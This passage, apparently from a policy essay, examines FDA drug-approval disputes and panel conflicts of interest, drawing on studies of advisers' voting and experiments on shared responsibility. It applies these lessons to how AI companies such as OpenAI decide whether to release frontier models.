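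Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled the committee and her own reviewers. Luciana Borio, then the agency's acting chief scientist, described the dispute in a memo on an internal appeal, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). In the most reliable data, eteplirsen had raised dystrophin by about 0.3% of the normal level. Ellis Unger, whose office had reviewed the drug, saw no reason to expect such a small increase to help anyone. Woodcock thought it was reasonably likely to help, and cited her thirty years at the agency. She had told the committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving drugs that fail but think little about the error of rejecting drugs that work, whose harm falls mostly on patients.

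She also argued that the manufacturer, Sarepta, "needed to be capitalized", since without an approval it could not afford to study eteplirsen and its similar drugs. There is some sense in this, because sales can pay for research that a rejection would end. But it has no bearing on whether the drug works, and the research has not settled that. BioPharma Dive (2025) reported that the only follow-up study the FDA required tests whether higher doses are better, not whether the drug slows the disease. Two sister drugs, which the FDA approved on the same surrogate endpoint, missed the main goal of a nine-year trial in November 2025. Sarepta blamed disruption from the pandemic. The failure counts against Woodcock's forecast, though the trial did not test eteplirsen itself.

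In a larger trial, 79 boys received eteplirsen for 96 weeks. According to *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy*, their dystrophin reached 0.63% of normal, and they lost walking ability and breathing function more slowly than similar patients had in the past. But comparisons with past patients are weak evidence, because care improves and families who join trials may differ from others.

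The quality of the decision is easier to judge than its outcome. Woodcock conceded that she had been leaning towards approval since 2014. She told the reviewers her conclusion in May 2016, before she had seen drafts of their final memos, and she signed her decision two days before Unger finished his. One reviewer told the appeal board that some of Woodcock's arguments about published research were new, and that the reviewer knew this research well but had not commented because Woodcock's mind seemed made up. Committees lose information in the same way when the chair speaks first. Woodcock may still have been right to approve the drug, but she decided without criticism that her staff could have given her.

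The board concluded that Unger had had an adequate chance to make his case, and Borio recommended against sending the decision back. But the board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or convene experts to do it. Califf declined to interfere with Woodcock's decision.

### Aducanumab

The vote on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm) was much more lopsided. One of the drug's two large trials had found a small benefit and the other none. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 members said no and one was uncertain. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022) describes this as ten votes against approval, which is a fair summary, although the committee was asked a narrower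 question.

In June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval because it cleared amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from the brain. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* points out that the agency had not asked the committee whether clearing plaque was an acceptable surrogate endpoint. Three members resigned. Officials had approved the drug for a reason the committee never voted on, so they had not exactly overruled its answer.

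The FDA gave the manufacturer, Biogen, nine years to confirm the benefit of aducanumab. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the trial without confirming it. Two other drugs that remove plaque, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials, so the officials' theory about plaque now looks better than it did in 2021. But nobody has shown that aducanumab itself helps patients, so the advisers' answer to the question they were asked still stands.

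### Elevidys

In May 2023 an FDA advisory committee voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne that is also made by Sarepta. Reviewers at the FDA's centre for biological products opposed approval because they doubted that the shortened dystrophin the therapy produces would predict a benefit. Peter Marks, the centre's director, sided with the committee's majority, overruled the reviewers and approved the therapy for boys aged four and five who could still walk.

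That October, the therapy missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, BioSpace reported in *Sarepta Fails Confirmatory Trial for DMD Therapy, Still Eyes Label Expansion*. Treated boys gained only 0.65 points more than the placebo group on a 34-point movement scale. Marks pointed to better results on secondary measures, such as how fast boys could stand up. In June 2024 he again overruled his reviewers, as well as two senior managers, and extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk. He did not take this second decision to a committee.

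In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment. Sarepta paused shipments for a time, and Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial* described the company and the FDA working to narrow the approved use. In November the FDA limited the therapy to patients who can walk and added a boxed warning. Both teenagers belonged to the group that Marks had added against his staff's advice. The staff had objected mainly because the benefit was unproven, so they had not predicted these deaths. But a patient who will probably gain nothing from a treatment should not run even a small risk of dying from it.

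### Favourable votes that aged badly

Committees have also backed drugs that were later withdrawn. In 2010 one voted 9 to 5 against lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug, partly because rats given it had developed tumours. After the company supplied more analyses, a second vote in 2012 went 18 to 4 in favour, with one abstention, and the FDA approved lorcaserin. A trial of about 12,000 people then found cancer in 7.7% of those on the drug and 7.1% of those on a placebo. The manufacturer withdrew it in February 2020 at the FDA's request.

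The gap seems to support the first committee's worry, but one of that size would arise by chance about one time in six, so lorcaserin may not cause cancer. The FDA followed both votes, so the case can't show whether officials or advisers judge better.

The verdict on a panel's advice can change over time, as it did with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia). In May 2007 an analysis of earlier trials linked the drug to a 43% higher risk of heart attack. In July a joint committee voted 20 to 3 that it increased the risk to the heart, and then 22 to 1 to keep it on sale. By 2010 the vote to keep it on sale looked like a mistake. At a new meeting, 12 of the 33 members wanted the drug withdrawn and ten wanted its use restricted. The FDA imposed tight restrictions, and European regulators suspended the drug.

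Three years later, the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on rosiglitazone after an independent team re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks. In 2020 a further analysis, using individual patients' records, again found more heart problems among people taking the drug, mainly heart failure. A researcher judging the 2007 vote would have called it wrong in 2011 but probably right in 2014.

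### Overrides in 2025 and 2026

It is too early to tell whether the advisers or the officials were right in the latest disagreements. BioSpace lists three votes that the FDA went against in 2025. The FDA approved Zusduri, for bladder cancer, and Blenrep, for multiple myeloma, after negative votes, and rejected SI-6603, an injection for slipped discs, after a positive one. The vote on Zusduri was 5 to 4. The committee voted separately on two Blenrep combinations, 5 to 3 against one and 7 to 1 against the other. The FDA approved only the combination with the closer vote, and only for patients who had already tried at least two other treatments. The Blenrep decision is a mismatch in a simple count, but the officials seem to have taken account of how close each vote was.

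Officials also overruled staff in cases where no committee had voted. Vinay Prasad, the critic of selinexor quoted earlier, replaced Marks in May 2025. That month he limited new COVID-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna to people aged 65 and over and younger people at high risk. Reviewers had supported wider use, but he considered the benefit to healthy younger people too uncertain. In February 2026 he signed a letter refusing to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, reportedly against the advice of his staff. About a week later the agency agreed to review it.

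Marks and Prasad both overruled their staff. Marks approved more than his reviewers wanted, while Prasad approved less, so any mistakes Prasad made will be harder to detect.

### Keeping score

Cases like these show how decisions go wrong. An official may commit herself before the reviews are in, or an agency may approve a drug on grounds it never put to its advisers. But the cases can't show how often either side is right, because people write about a drug when it fails or causes an uproar. In 2011 the FDA approved roflumilast, a drug for chronic lung disease, after its advisers voted against it. Few remember this, because the drug has been sold without much controversy since.

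Daval and colleagues' study included only 20 approvals after an unfavourable vote. Even if all of them had a clear result, one side would have to be right about at least 15 before statisticians, by their usual standard, would rule out luck.

The FDA could learn more by asking for probabilities. Before each decision, every committee member and every official with a say would privately write down the chance of a few precisely defined events, such as a certain trial showing a benefit on its main measure by a certain date. Each forecast would then get a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 2007 committee had put the chance of the later bevacizumab trials confirming the benefit at 40% on average, and the deciding official at 70%. The trials did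 not confirm it, so the committee's average forecast would have scored 0.16 and the official's 0.49.

The bevacizumab trials would have suited this method because they were already running and would probably have produced results whatever the FDA decided. Questions about such trials let researchers score forecasts on rejected drugs too, which fills part of the gap in the evidence. Someone outside the agency should define the outcomes and score the forecasts. If the outcome were whether the FDA later added a warning, an official who had approved the drug could influence her own score.

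If the committee's average score were better by 0.04, and the difference between the two scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across drugs, the method would need forecasts on about 100 drugs to distinguish the gap from chance. Committees review too few drugs for that, but the FDA approves about 40 new drugs a year, and members could submit forecasts on all of them without meeting. Two or three years of decisions would then be enough, plus the wait for results.

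Forecasters should also write down how much worse they consider one error than the other. Woodcock and the committee may have disagreed about how likely eteplirsen was to work, or only about how likely it had to be to justify approval, and their votes and memos don't make fully clear which. If the official recorded both the forecast and this weighting, anyone could check on the day of the decision whether it followed from the official's beliefs, without waiting ten years for a trial.

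## Conflicts of interest on panels and in officials

Scoring forecasts helps only if people write down what they really think, and a personal stake can distort their views. A conflict of interest is a financial, career or political stake that could sway a person's judgment. A committee member has one if she earns consulting fees from the maker of the drug under review. So does a chief executive whose shares will rise when a new model goes on sale.

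A person can have a conflict of interest without being swayed by it. The committee member may judge the drug exactly as she would have without the fees. Outsiders can often find out about the fees, but they can't observe whether the fees affected her judgment, and she may not know herself.

A personal stake can also change a decision without changing how anyone reads the evidence. In the earlier comparison of expected losses, a company should release a model if *p*, the chance of severe harm, is below *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the loss from a false hold and *L* the loss from a false release. Suppose the decider personally loses *B* from any hold, perhaps through a delayed bonus, and counts that loss along with the public's. She will then release the model if *p* is below (*C* + *B*)/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *C*, an impartial decider accepts a risk of up to 1 in 100, while a decider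 whose *B* equals *C* accepts up to 2 in 100.

### How advisers with ties have voted

Members with and without ties to industry vote on the same drugs at FDA committees, so their votes can be compared to look for bias. Peter Lurie, then at Public Citizen, led an early comparison, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), based on transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but members stepped aside in only about 1% of cases. At 76 of the meetings, the committee voted yes or no on a particular product. The FDA then commissioned a larger study by Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (2009), which used the same methods and added later meetings, including some on vaccines and medical devices.

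The table shows how likely members with a tie were to vote for the product, compared with members at the same meeting who had none. A figure above 1 means members with a tie were more likely to vote for it, and a range that includes 1 means the difference could be due to chance.

| Members' tie | Lurie and colleagues (76 meetings) | Ackerley and colleagues (172 meetings) |
|---|---|---|
| To the product's maker | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
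| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

Members with a tie to the maker were no more likely to support the product under review, while those with a tie to a competitor were somewhat more likely to. The FDA concluded that advisers tend to vote against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that any tie may indicate sympathy for the industry in general. A competitor's interest is also unclear, since the approval of one drug may ease the way for a similar one. In 2001 Public Citizen had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, and the FDA was defending its committees, so both had a stake in how people interpreted these results.

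The figures for ties to the maker matter most but are the least reliable, because few meetings could contribute to them. Only 11 meetings in the first study and 39 in the second had both a divided vote and at least one member with such ties.

Both research teams also examined how the votes would have changed without the members who had ties. Lurie and colleagues found that the margin would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but no result would have changed. Much of that difference arises because removing anyone from a 10 to 0 vote reduces the margin. When Ackerley and colleagues set unanimous votes aside, removing members with ties to the maker made the margin less favourable 19 times and more favourable 18 times. Removing everyone with any tie would have changed the result at 7 of 139 meetings, but at six of those it would only have created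 or broken a deadlock. The only clear reversal would have been of a 9 to 6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for children under five.

Pham-Kanter's much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), found the bias that the first two had missed. She analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions between 1997 and 2011, and separated members whose only ties were to the maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. Compared with members who had no ties, the odds of voting in the maker's favour were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to the maker, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on one of the maker's advisory boards and no competitor's. If a member with no ties has a 60% chance of voting for a drug, these ratios correspond to chances of 69% and 88%. Members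 with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not vote measurably differently from members with no ties.

The earlier studies grouped people who had ties to both the maker and its competitors with people who worked only for the maker, which would have hidden a bias found only among the latter. They also covered far fewer votes. Someone who works for several companies may be harder for any one of them to influence, or may be a prominent specialist whom every company wants to hire. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) adds that people who owned part of the maker, or were paid to speak for it, also tended to vote more favourably, while those who took honoraria from both the maker and its competitors tended to vote less favourably. With so many kinds of tie tested, a few differences would appear by chance, but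 the result for advisory boards is strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Whether panel members with conflicts seem to favor approval can depend on how a conflict is defined. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that members who had conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those who had conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. The broader definition probably includes more leading specialists, who may be harder to impress. Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that expertise affected members' votes than that conflicts did.

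*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand of 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022, found mixed evidence on how ties affect members' votes. The results may differ because the size of the bias depends on the kind of tie. Pham-Kanter's study is the most informative on this point because it is large and separates loyalty to one company from work for many. It suggests that a panel's organisers should worry most about people who depend on the company under review.

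### The 2005 vote on painkillers

Financial ties rarely change a committee's result, partly because most votes aren't close. Two votes were close in February 2005, when a committee considered the painkillers Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex after evidence that drugs of their class, COX-2 inhibitors, could harm the heart. Members who had received consulting fees from one or more of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. According to Lurie and colleagues, the committee would have voted against two of the three drugs if the members with conflicts had not taken part. Their own study did not include this meeting, which took place after the period they covered and which the FDA had classed as general.

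A gap of 37 percentage points is large, but it doesn't prove that the fees caused it. Specialists who consult for painkiller makers may also treat the patients who most need the drugs, and may know better how badly those patients do on alternatives. Still, the committee backed Vioxx by only two votes, so a slight bias in a few members could have decided the result. The officials did not simply follow the votes. In April 2005 the FDA asked the maker of Bextra to withdraw it, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

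### Later payments and public speakers

The FDA asks advisers about their current and recent ties, but a company can also reward them after they vote. Charles Piller's investigation for *Science* (2018) traced industry payments to 107 physicians who had advised on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million.

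These sums don't show that anyone sold a vote, since companies and the FDA choose from the same few leading cardiologists. A better test would compare the later income of members who voted for a drug with that of members who voted against it. But even without an agreement, advisers know that companies hire people they get on with, and that could influence their votes.

Piller also found that the FDA had missed some earlier ties. In journal articles published around the time they served, 11 of the 17 physicians who received the most had acknowledged support from competitors of the drugs they reviewed, and five of those 11 had also acknowledged support from a maker of those drugs. The FDA had publicly noted none of this. It relies on advisers to report their own ties, and it could not find the forms of two physicians who thought they had reported theirs.

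Patients and consumers have their own seats on the committees, and their representatives' ties to drug companies tend to be indirect. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group took money from the maker of the drug under review. Often nobody disclosed the connection at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected the votes.

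Members of the public who speak at the meetings have no vote, but they may influence those who do. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* describes a 2025 study of 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings. About 82% of the speakers supported the drug, and 43% disclosed a conflict, usually money from a drug company to them or their organisation. Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug, which implies support of roughly 87% among them and 78% among the rest. The earlier studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed found a larger difference, with the odds of favourable testimony three to six times as high for speakers with conflicts.

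Money is probably not the main reason the testimony is one-sided. Among patients who had taken the drug, and their families, 99% supported approval. Patients helped by a drug have a good reason to travel to a meeting, and patients who died in the trial cannot attend. The study did not measure whether the speakers changed any votes.

### What it costs to exclude experts

An organisation could remove these worries by choosing only people without ties, but it might lose its best-informed members. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) describes how the scientists with the most experience of a product may be the ones the rules disqualify. People who own blood banks, for instance, do not generally sit on the FDA's committee on blood products. The economist John Calfee, who sometimes consulted for industry himself, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* that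 academics become prominent through research and companies try to hire the best researchers. The cardiologist Jonathan Halperin preferred experienced advisers to "a bunch of unconflicted high school students". His own later payments appeared in the *Science* investigation, and he denied that they had influenced his vote.

The FDA has come close to excluding advisers with conflicts of interest. A 2007 law capped the number of waivers it could give them, and the agency's 2008 guidance ruled out waivers for anyone whose relevant holdings exceeded $50,000. Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members then fell sharply and that votes for approval became more common, which Congress had not intended. The head of the FDA's drug centre complained in 2011 that vacancies had become hard to fill.

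However, the committees switched to simultaneous voting in August 2007, weeks before the new law took effect, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two changes. The drugs that committees recommended after 2007 also later received fewer new safety warnings than earlier ones. If exclusion did make the committees worse, something else improved them at least as much.

In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) offered another argument against excluding members with conflicts. These members were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with the FDA when it approved a drug. Golec and Cooper treated the FDA's decision as a rough measure of the right answer. But if officials also lean towards approval, members who share that bias will agree with them more often. A lawyer from the drug company Pfizer sat on the board of overseers that reviews the work of the institute that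 published their report, which is another conflict that may have had no effect.

Some experts have no industry ties. In 7 of the 16 committees studied by Lurie and colleagues, at most 20% of participants had conflicts. *Science* found that 47 of the 118 advisers and federal scientists who had served on the panels it examined took less than $800 from drug companies afterwards. Nobody has shown that these people were as knowledgeable as the rest.

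Excluding experts with conflicts of interest may also remove the most useful votes. In the earlier example, each reviewer's vote multiplied or divided the odds that a model is safe by 4. Suppose a specialist misreads the evidence only 10% of the time, but owns shares in the company that lead her to vote for release in a third of the cases where she reads the evidence as unfavourable. Her vote for release then multiplies the odds by only about 2.3, but her vote against still divides them by 9, because she never votes against a model unless she thinks it is dangerous. An official who knows about the shares should discount her approval and take her objection very seriously, whereas a panel that simply counts votes gives both the same weight as anyone else's.

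### When the person with the stake decides alone

The same stake does more damage when the person who holds it decides alone. The earlier panel of five, which needs four votes to release a model, releases 0.7% of dangerous models. If one member has shares that affect her as they did the specialist, the panel releases 1.4%. If she decides alone, the shares raise the proportion of dangerous models released from 20% to 47%, because nobody else can vote against release.

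Governments apply stricter rules to officials than to advisers. Regular US federal employees can almost never accept outside pay. According to Ackerley and colleagues, an outside adviser with a conflict can get a waiver if the committee needs her expertise enough, but a regular employee can get one only if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect her work.

Officials can still profit later. The investigation by *Science* also identified 16 FDA medical staff who had worked on the 28 drugs. According to the news site Science & Enterprise, 11 of them had left to work or consult for the companies that had submitted the drugs. As with the advisers, this may mean only that companies value people who know the FDA, and they might even prefer reviewers known for rigour. But a reviewer who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid antagonising the companies.

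Political pressure is harder to document than financial interests. Advisers usually serve fixed terms and earn their living elsewhere, whereas a senior official may lose her job over one unwelcome decision. Peter Marks, who overruled his staff on Elevidys, left the FDA in March 2025 after the health department reportedly told him to resign or be fired. Most of his disputes with the department were about vaccines.

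Panels can come under political pressure too. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines, citing conflicts of interest as a reason. An official who may remove advisers for having conflicts can also use that power to remove advisers who disagree with him.

Strong convictions can close a person's mind, as money and politics can. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* distinguishes financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", in which a member is too convinced of a view to weigh the evidence. Janet Woodcock had no known financial stake in eteplirsen, but one of her reviewers held back arguments because Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind. Disclosure forms do not reveal such bias, and a rule against strong opinions would exclude most people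 who had thought about the subject.

### Who has a stake in an AI release

The people who advise an AI company on whether to release a model usually work for that company. OpenAI's SAG, for example, consists of company leaders. The FDA wouldn't let any of them vote on their employer's product. Even the industry representative on its committees, who speaks for companies in general, has no vote.

Pham-Kanter found the strongest bias among people who worked with one company and not its competitors, and employees are in that position. Most employees also hold shares or options. Panel members can outvote a colleague who has a personal stake, but that doesn't help when they all share the stake. If owning shares biased all five reviewers in the earlier example, the panel would release 15% of dangerous models instead of 0.7%. When a false release is 100 times as bad as a false hold, the panel's expected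 loss would triple, from 0.28 to 0.87, and the company would do almost as well by releasing nothing. These figures depend on the size of the bias, which is invented. Employees also have reasons to favor holding a model back, since many joined to work on safety and a disaster could ruin the company.

Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, argue that advisers' shareholdings may matter less than people assume. They found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the companies' share prices. But investors can often predict the vote, so the price may have moved before the meeting. An adviser with shares whose vote could reverse the expected result would therefore have more at stake than the average price change suggests, and an executive who can cancel the launch of the company's main product has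 even more at stake than that adviser.

The executives who decide on releases have different financial stakes in their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, are both founders and shareholders, so Kaplan's agreement is a weaker check on financial bias than on ordinary mistakes. An executive without shares can still be influenced by salary, reputation and competition with other companies.

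The staff who test the models depend on the same executives for their jobs. Nothing in OpenAI's framework prevents its leaders from reorganising a team whose findings delay a product, whichever side is right in the dispute that Constantin reported about the company's preparedness team.

OpenAI's SSC is more independent than it was. When OpenAI (2024) formed the committee in May of that year, Altman was a member, so the chief executive helped to oversee his own decisions. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that he had left by September. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has no seat on the company's board. But the committee also has an institutional conflict of interest, because it is part of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and holds a large share of its equity. If the committee stops a profitable release, the foundation may have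 less to spend on charity. No member gains personally from this, but anyone who cares about the foundation's other work has a reason to favour the company's growth.

### Paul Christiano's two roles

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He was also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests frontier models. The interests of his two employers could easily conflict. An official who helps run a company's safety committee might be too lenient with its models or too harsh on its competitors', or people might suspect him of it.

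The foundation addressed this in a footnote to its announcement, which said that Christiano, as a government adviser, would recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal sensibly covers competitors' models too, but it means he will no longer evaluate frontier models for the government, work the foundation cited as one of his qualifications. The field is so small that one appointment can strengthen a company's oversight and weaken the government's.

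The recusal applies to his government role but not to his seat on the SSC, so he could still vote there on a release that the administration employing him wants to stop or speed up. Such a conflict is plausible, since White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 only three months earlier. He also cannot forget what he learned in government about other companies' models. The announcement does not specify who will check that he keeps to the recusal.

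Christiano's opinions don't suggest that he will be lenient. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and doubted that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it enough. Someone who wants faster releases might call these views an intellectual bias. He also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify, a standard that the SSC's confidential proceedings do not meet.

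### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

Disclosure lets people take part if they reveal their stakes. This keeps their knowledge available but does little to change the stakes. After the FDA asked for fuller disclosure in 2002, Lurie and colleagues found that advisers almost always gave the type and value of a conflict, but about as many had conflicts as before. Disclosure also relies on listeners to discount the advice correctly. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. They exaggerated more when they disclosed this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough.

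Recusal, or stepping aside from a particular case, suits panels because the remaining members can still decide. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four members in 2025, so one recusal would remove a quarter of the votes. The FDA has also used a milder form, in which a member joins the discussion but does not vote. The panel keeps that member's specialist knowledge, though a persuasive member may still influence the result.

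A single official is much harder to replace. A chief executive can't step aside from every release of the company's main products, and a deputy who took over would also have a conflict, because they would report to the chief executive and probably own shares too.

Exclusion bars people with certain ties from the role altogether. It works best against conflicts that a whole group shares, but it also loses the most expertise. That loss may be greater in AI than at the FDA because so few people outside the companies have worked on frontier models. A company could limit the loss by excluding employees only from the vote and letting them test the model, write the reports and answer questions. The outsiders who vote would then depend on employees for evidence, so they would need the right to order their own tests.

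None of the three deals with later rewards unless the rules explicitly cover them. Some medical organisations ask people who write treatment guidelines to avoid financial relationships with affected companies for a period afterwards. An AI company could ask the same of outside reviewers, who might otherwise hope for a job with the company whose model they are judging. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, told *Science* that a ban on future payments would be difficult and might drive some experts away, but was worth discussing. A ban of a year or two would be a small burden for a professor, but a much larger one for a young researcher whose likely employers are the few companies that build such models.

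## Responsibility, publicity and speed

There is a serious case for giving the decision to one official, even though a biased person does more damage deciding alone than on a panel. She can ask a panel to vote before she decides, and so keep the accuracy that several judgments provide. Because only her name is on the decision, she can't point to colleagues who voted the same way, which should make her examine the evidence more carefully. She can also act within hours. If she decides badly, her employer can dismiss her or the victims can sue her, which removes a poor judge and warns her successor.

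### Harm that no single vote decides

There is some evidence that people behave worse when they share a decision. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money and had a mouse killed. The others decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who chose to kill received €10, and one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. In these groups, 58.6% took the money. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, as participants learned afterwards.)

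Falk and colleagues explain the difference by how likely each person thought it was that her own choice would matter. Let *q* be the chance she gives to the other seven all refusing. If she refuses too, she saves the mice with probability *q*, so she refuses only if the deaths trouble her more than 1/*q* times as much as giving up the €10 would. When she decides alone, *q* is 1. If she thinks *q* is a quarter, the deaths have to trouble her more than four times as much as giving up the money. As this predicts, the people who thought they were unlikely to be decisive were the most willing to kill. But about 18% of those who were certain that their choice made no difference still refused, so some people don't reason this way.

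The effect was moderate, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. But it appeared again when the choice was between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When people made that choice a second time, only those in groups became more selfish.

Every group in the mouse experiment lost all its mice, mostly because the rule let any one member cause the harm. Even if only 46% of group members had chosen to kill, fewer than one group in a hundred would have saved its mice. This rule resembles several AI developers each deciding alone more than it resembles a panel. In a version of the charity experiment where people chose in turn, almost nobody gave to the charity after learning that someone before them had kept the money. A chief executive who thinks a competitor will release a similar model anyway has the same excuse, even if she is solely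 responsible within her own company.

How easily panel members can excuse their votes depends on how many votes a release needs. Under a simple majority, a member who votes to release a doubtful model can tell herself that it would have passed without her. If release has to be unanimous, any member can prevent it, so nobody who votes in favour can say that. But unanimity also holds back many safe models and gives reviewers a reason to defer to their colleagues' approval, which they have only assumed.

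Other people may also assign blame according to who cast the deciding vote. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) had people vote one after another, then let those who lost from an unpopular result punish the voters. Those who lost punished the decisive voter significantly more than the rest. Some voters seem to have expected this, because they voted strategically to leave the deciding vote to someone later in the sequence. But the thesis *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making* could not replicate the main result. In its experiment, punishment depended on how unkind a voter's choice was, whether or not it was decisive.

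If the original finding is right, voting in turn gives panel members a reason to avoid a hard decision as well as a chance to copy each other. Simultaneous voting prevents both, but then nobody can be identified as the decisive voter. A single official always makes the decision herself, so the argument for using one is sound on this point.

### When having to answer for a decision helps

Accountability makes people think better only under some conditions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on people who expect to have to justify their judgments. They think more carefully and self-critically if they learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and if they don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and judges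 how they reached the decision more than how it turned out. People who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments that they were right. Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that only specialised, carefully crafted forms of accountability help.

Most of this research took place in laboratories, but one experiment put advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. *Do the Right Thing* reports that having to answer for their choices could lead the staff to stress either the most accurate information or what the people they answered to would find acceptable.

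The chief executive of an AI company meets few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. She knows that investors want the model on sale, she may have announced a launch date, and most of her audience will judge her by results. People would blame a public official for a disaster but would rarely learn of a safe model she had blocked, so she would have reason to block too many models. Making one person answerable could therefore increase false releases in a company and false holds in a government.

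A company could improve the conditions for either kind of decider at little cost. Before the test results arrive, it could tell its chief executive or panel members that an outside reviewer will later examine their written reasons, whatever happens to the model.

One person can also avoid responsibility if nobody names her, and OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra did not name whoever made the decision.

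### Dismissal, lawsuits and pressure

The threat of a lawsuit probably adds little to a decision-maker's caution. US federal employees generally can't be sued personally for negligence in their work. Executives usually have insurance, and victims would normally sue the company, which has more money. Nobody could pay damages on the scale of the harms that OpenAI counts as severe. Once a possible loss exceeds everything a person owns, a larger one gives her no further financial reason to be careful.

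Dismissal is a more realistic threat, but only if the organisation can manage without the person. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in the job within five days. A board would find it easier to replace one member of a safety panel.

An official whom a superior can easily dismiss is also easy for a government or investors to pressure. Suppose somebody powerful wants a dangerous model released, and any one person would give in with probability 30%. A single official then releases the model 30% of the time. If five panel members would otherwise all oppose the release, and they give in independently, a majority gives in only 16% of the time. If release requires four votes, the panel releases the model 3% of the time.

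The strict voting rule that protects a company against pressure to release a model also makes it easier to block a safe one. If all five members would have approved the model, someone pressing them to block it has to win over only two, and succeeds 47% of the time, compared with 30% when a single official decides.

These figures assume that members give in independently of one another. If one executive can appoint and dismiss all of them, they may give in together, and the panel is then no safer than a single official. The US health secretary, for example, removed all 17 members of the vaccine committee at once.

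### What happened when the Fed's debates became public

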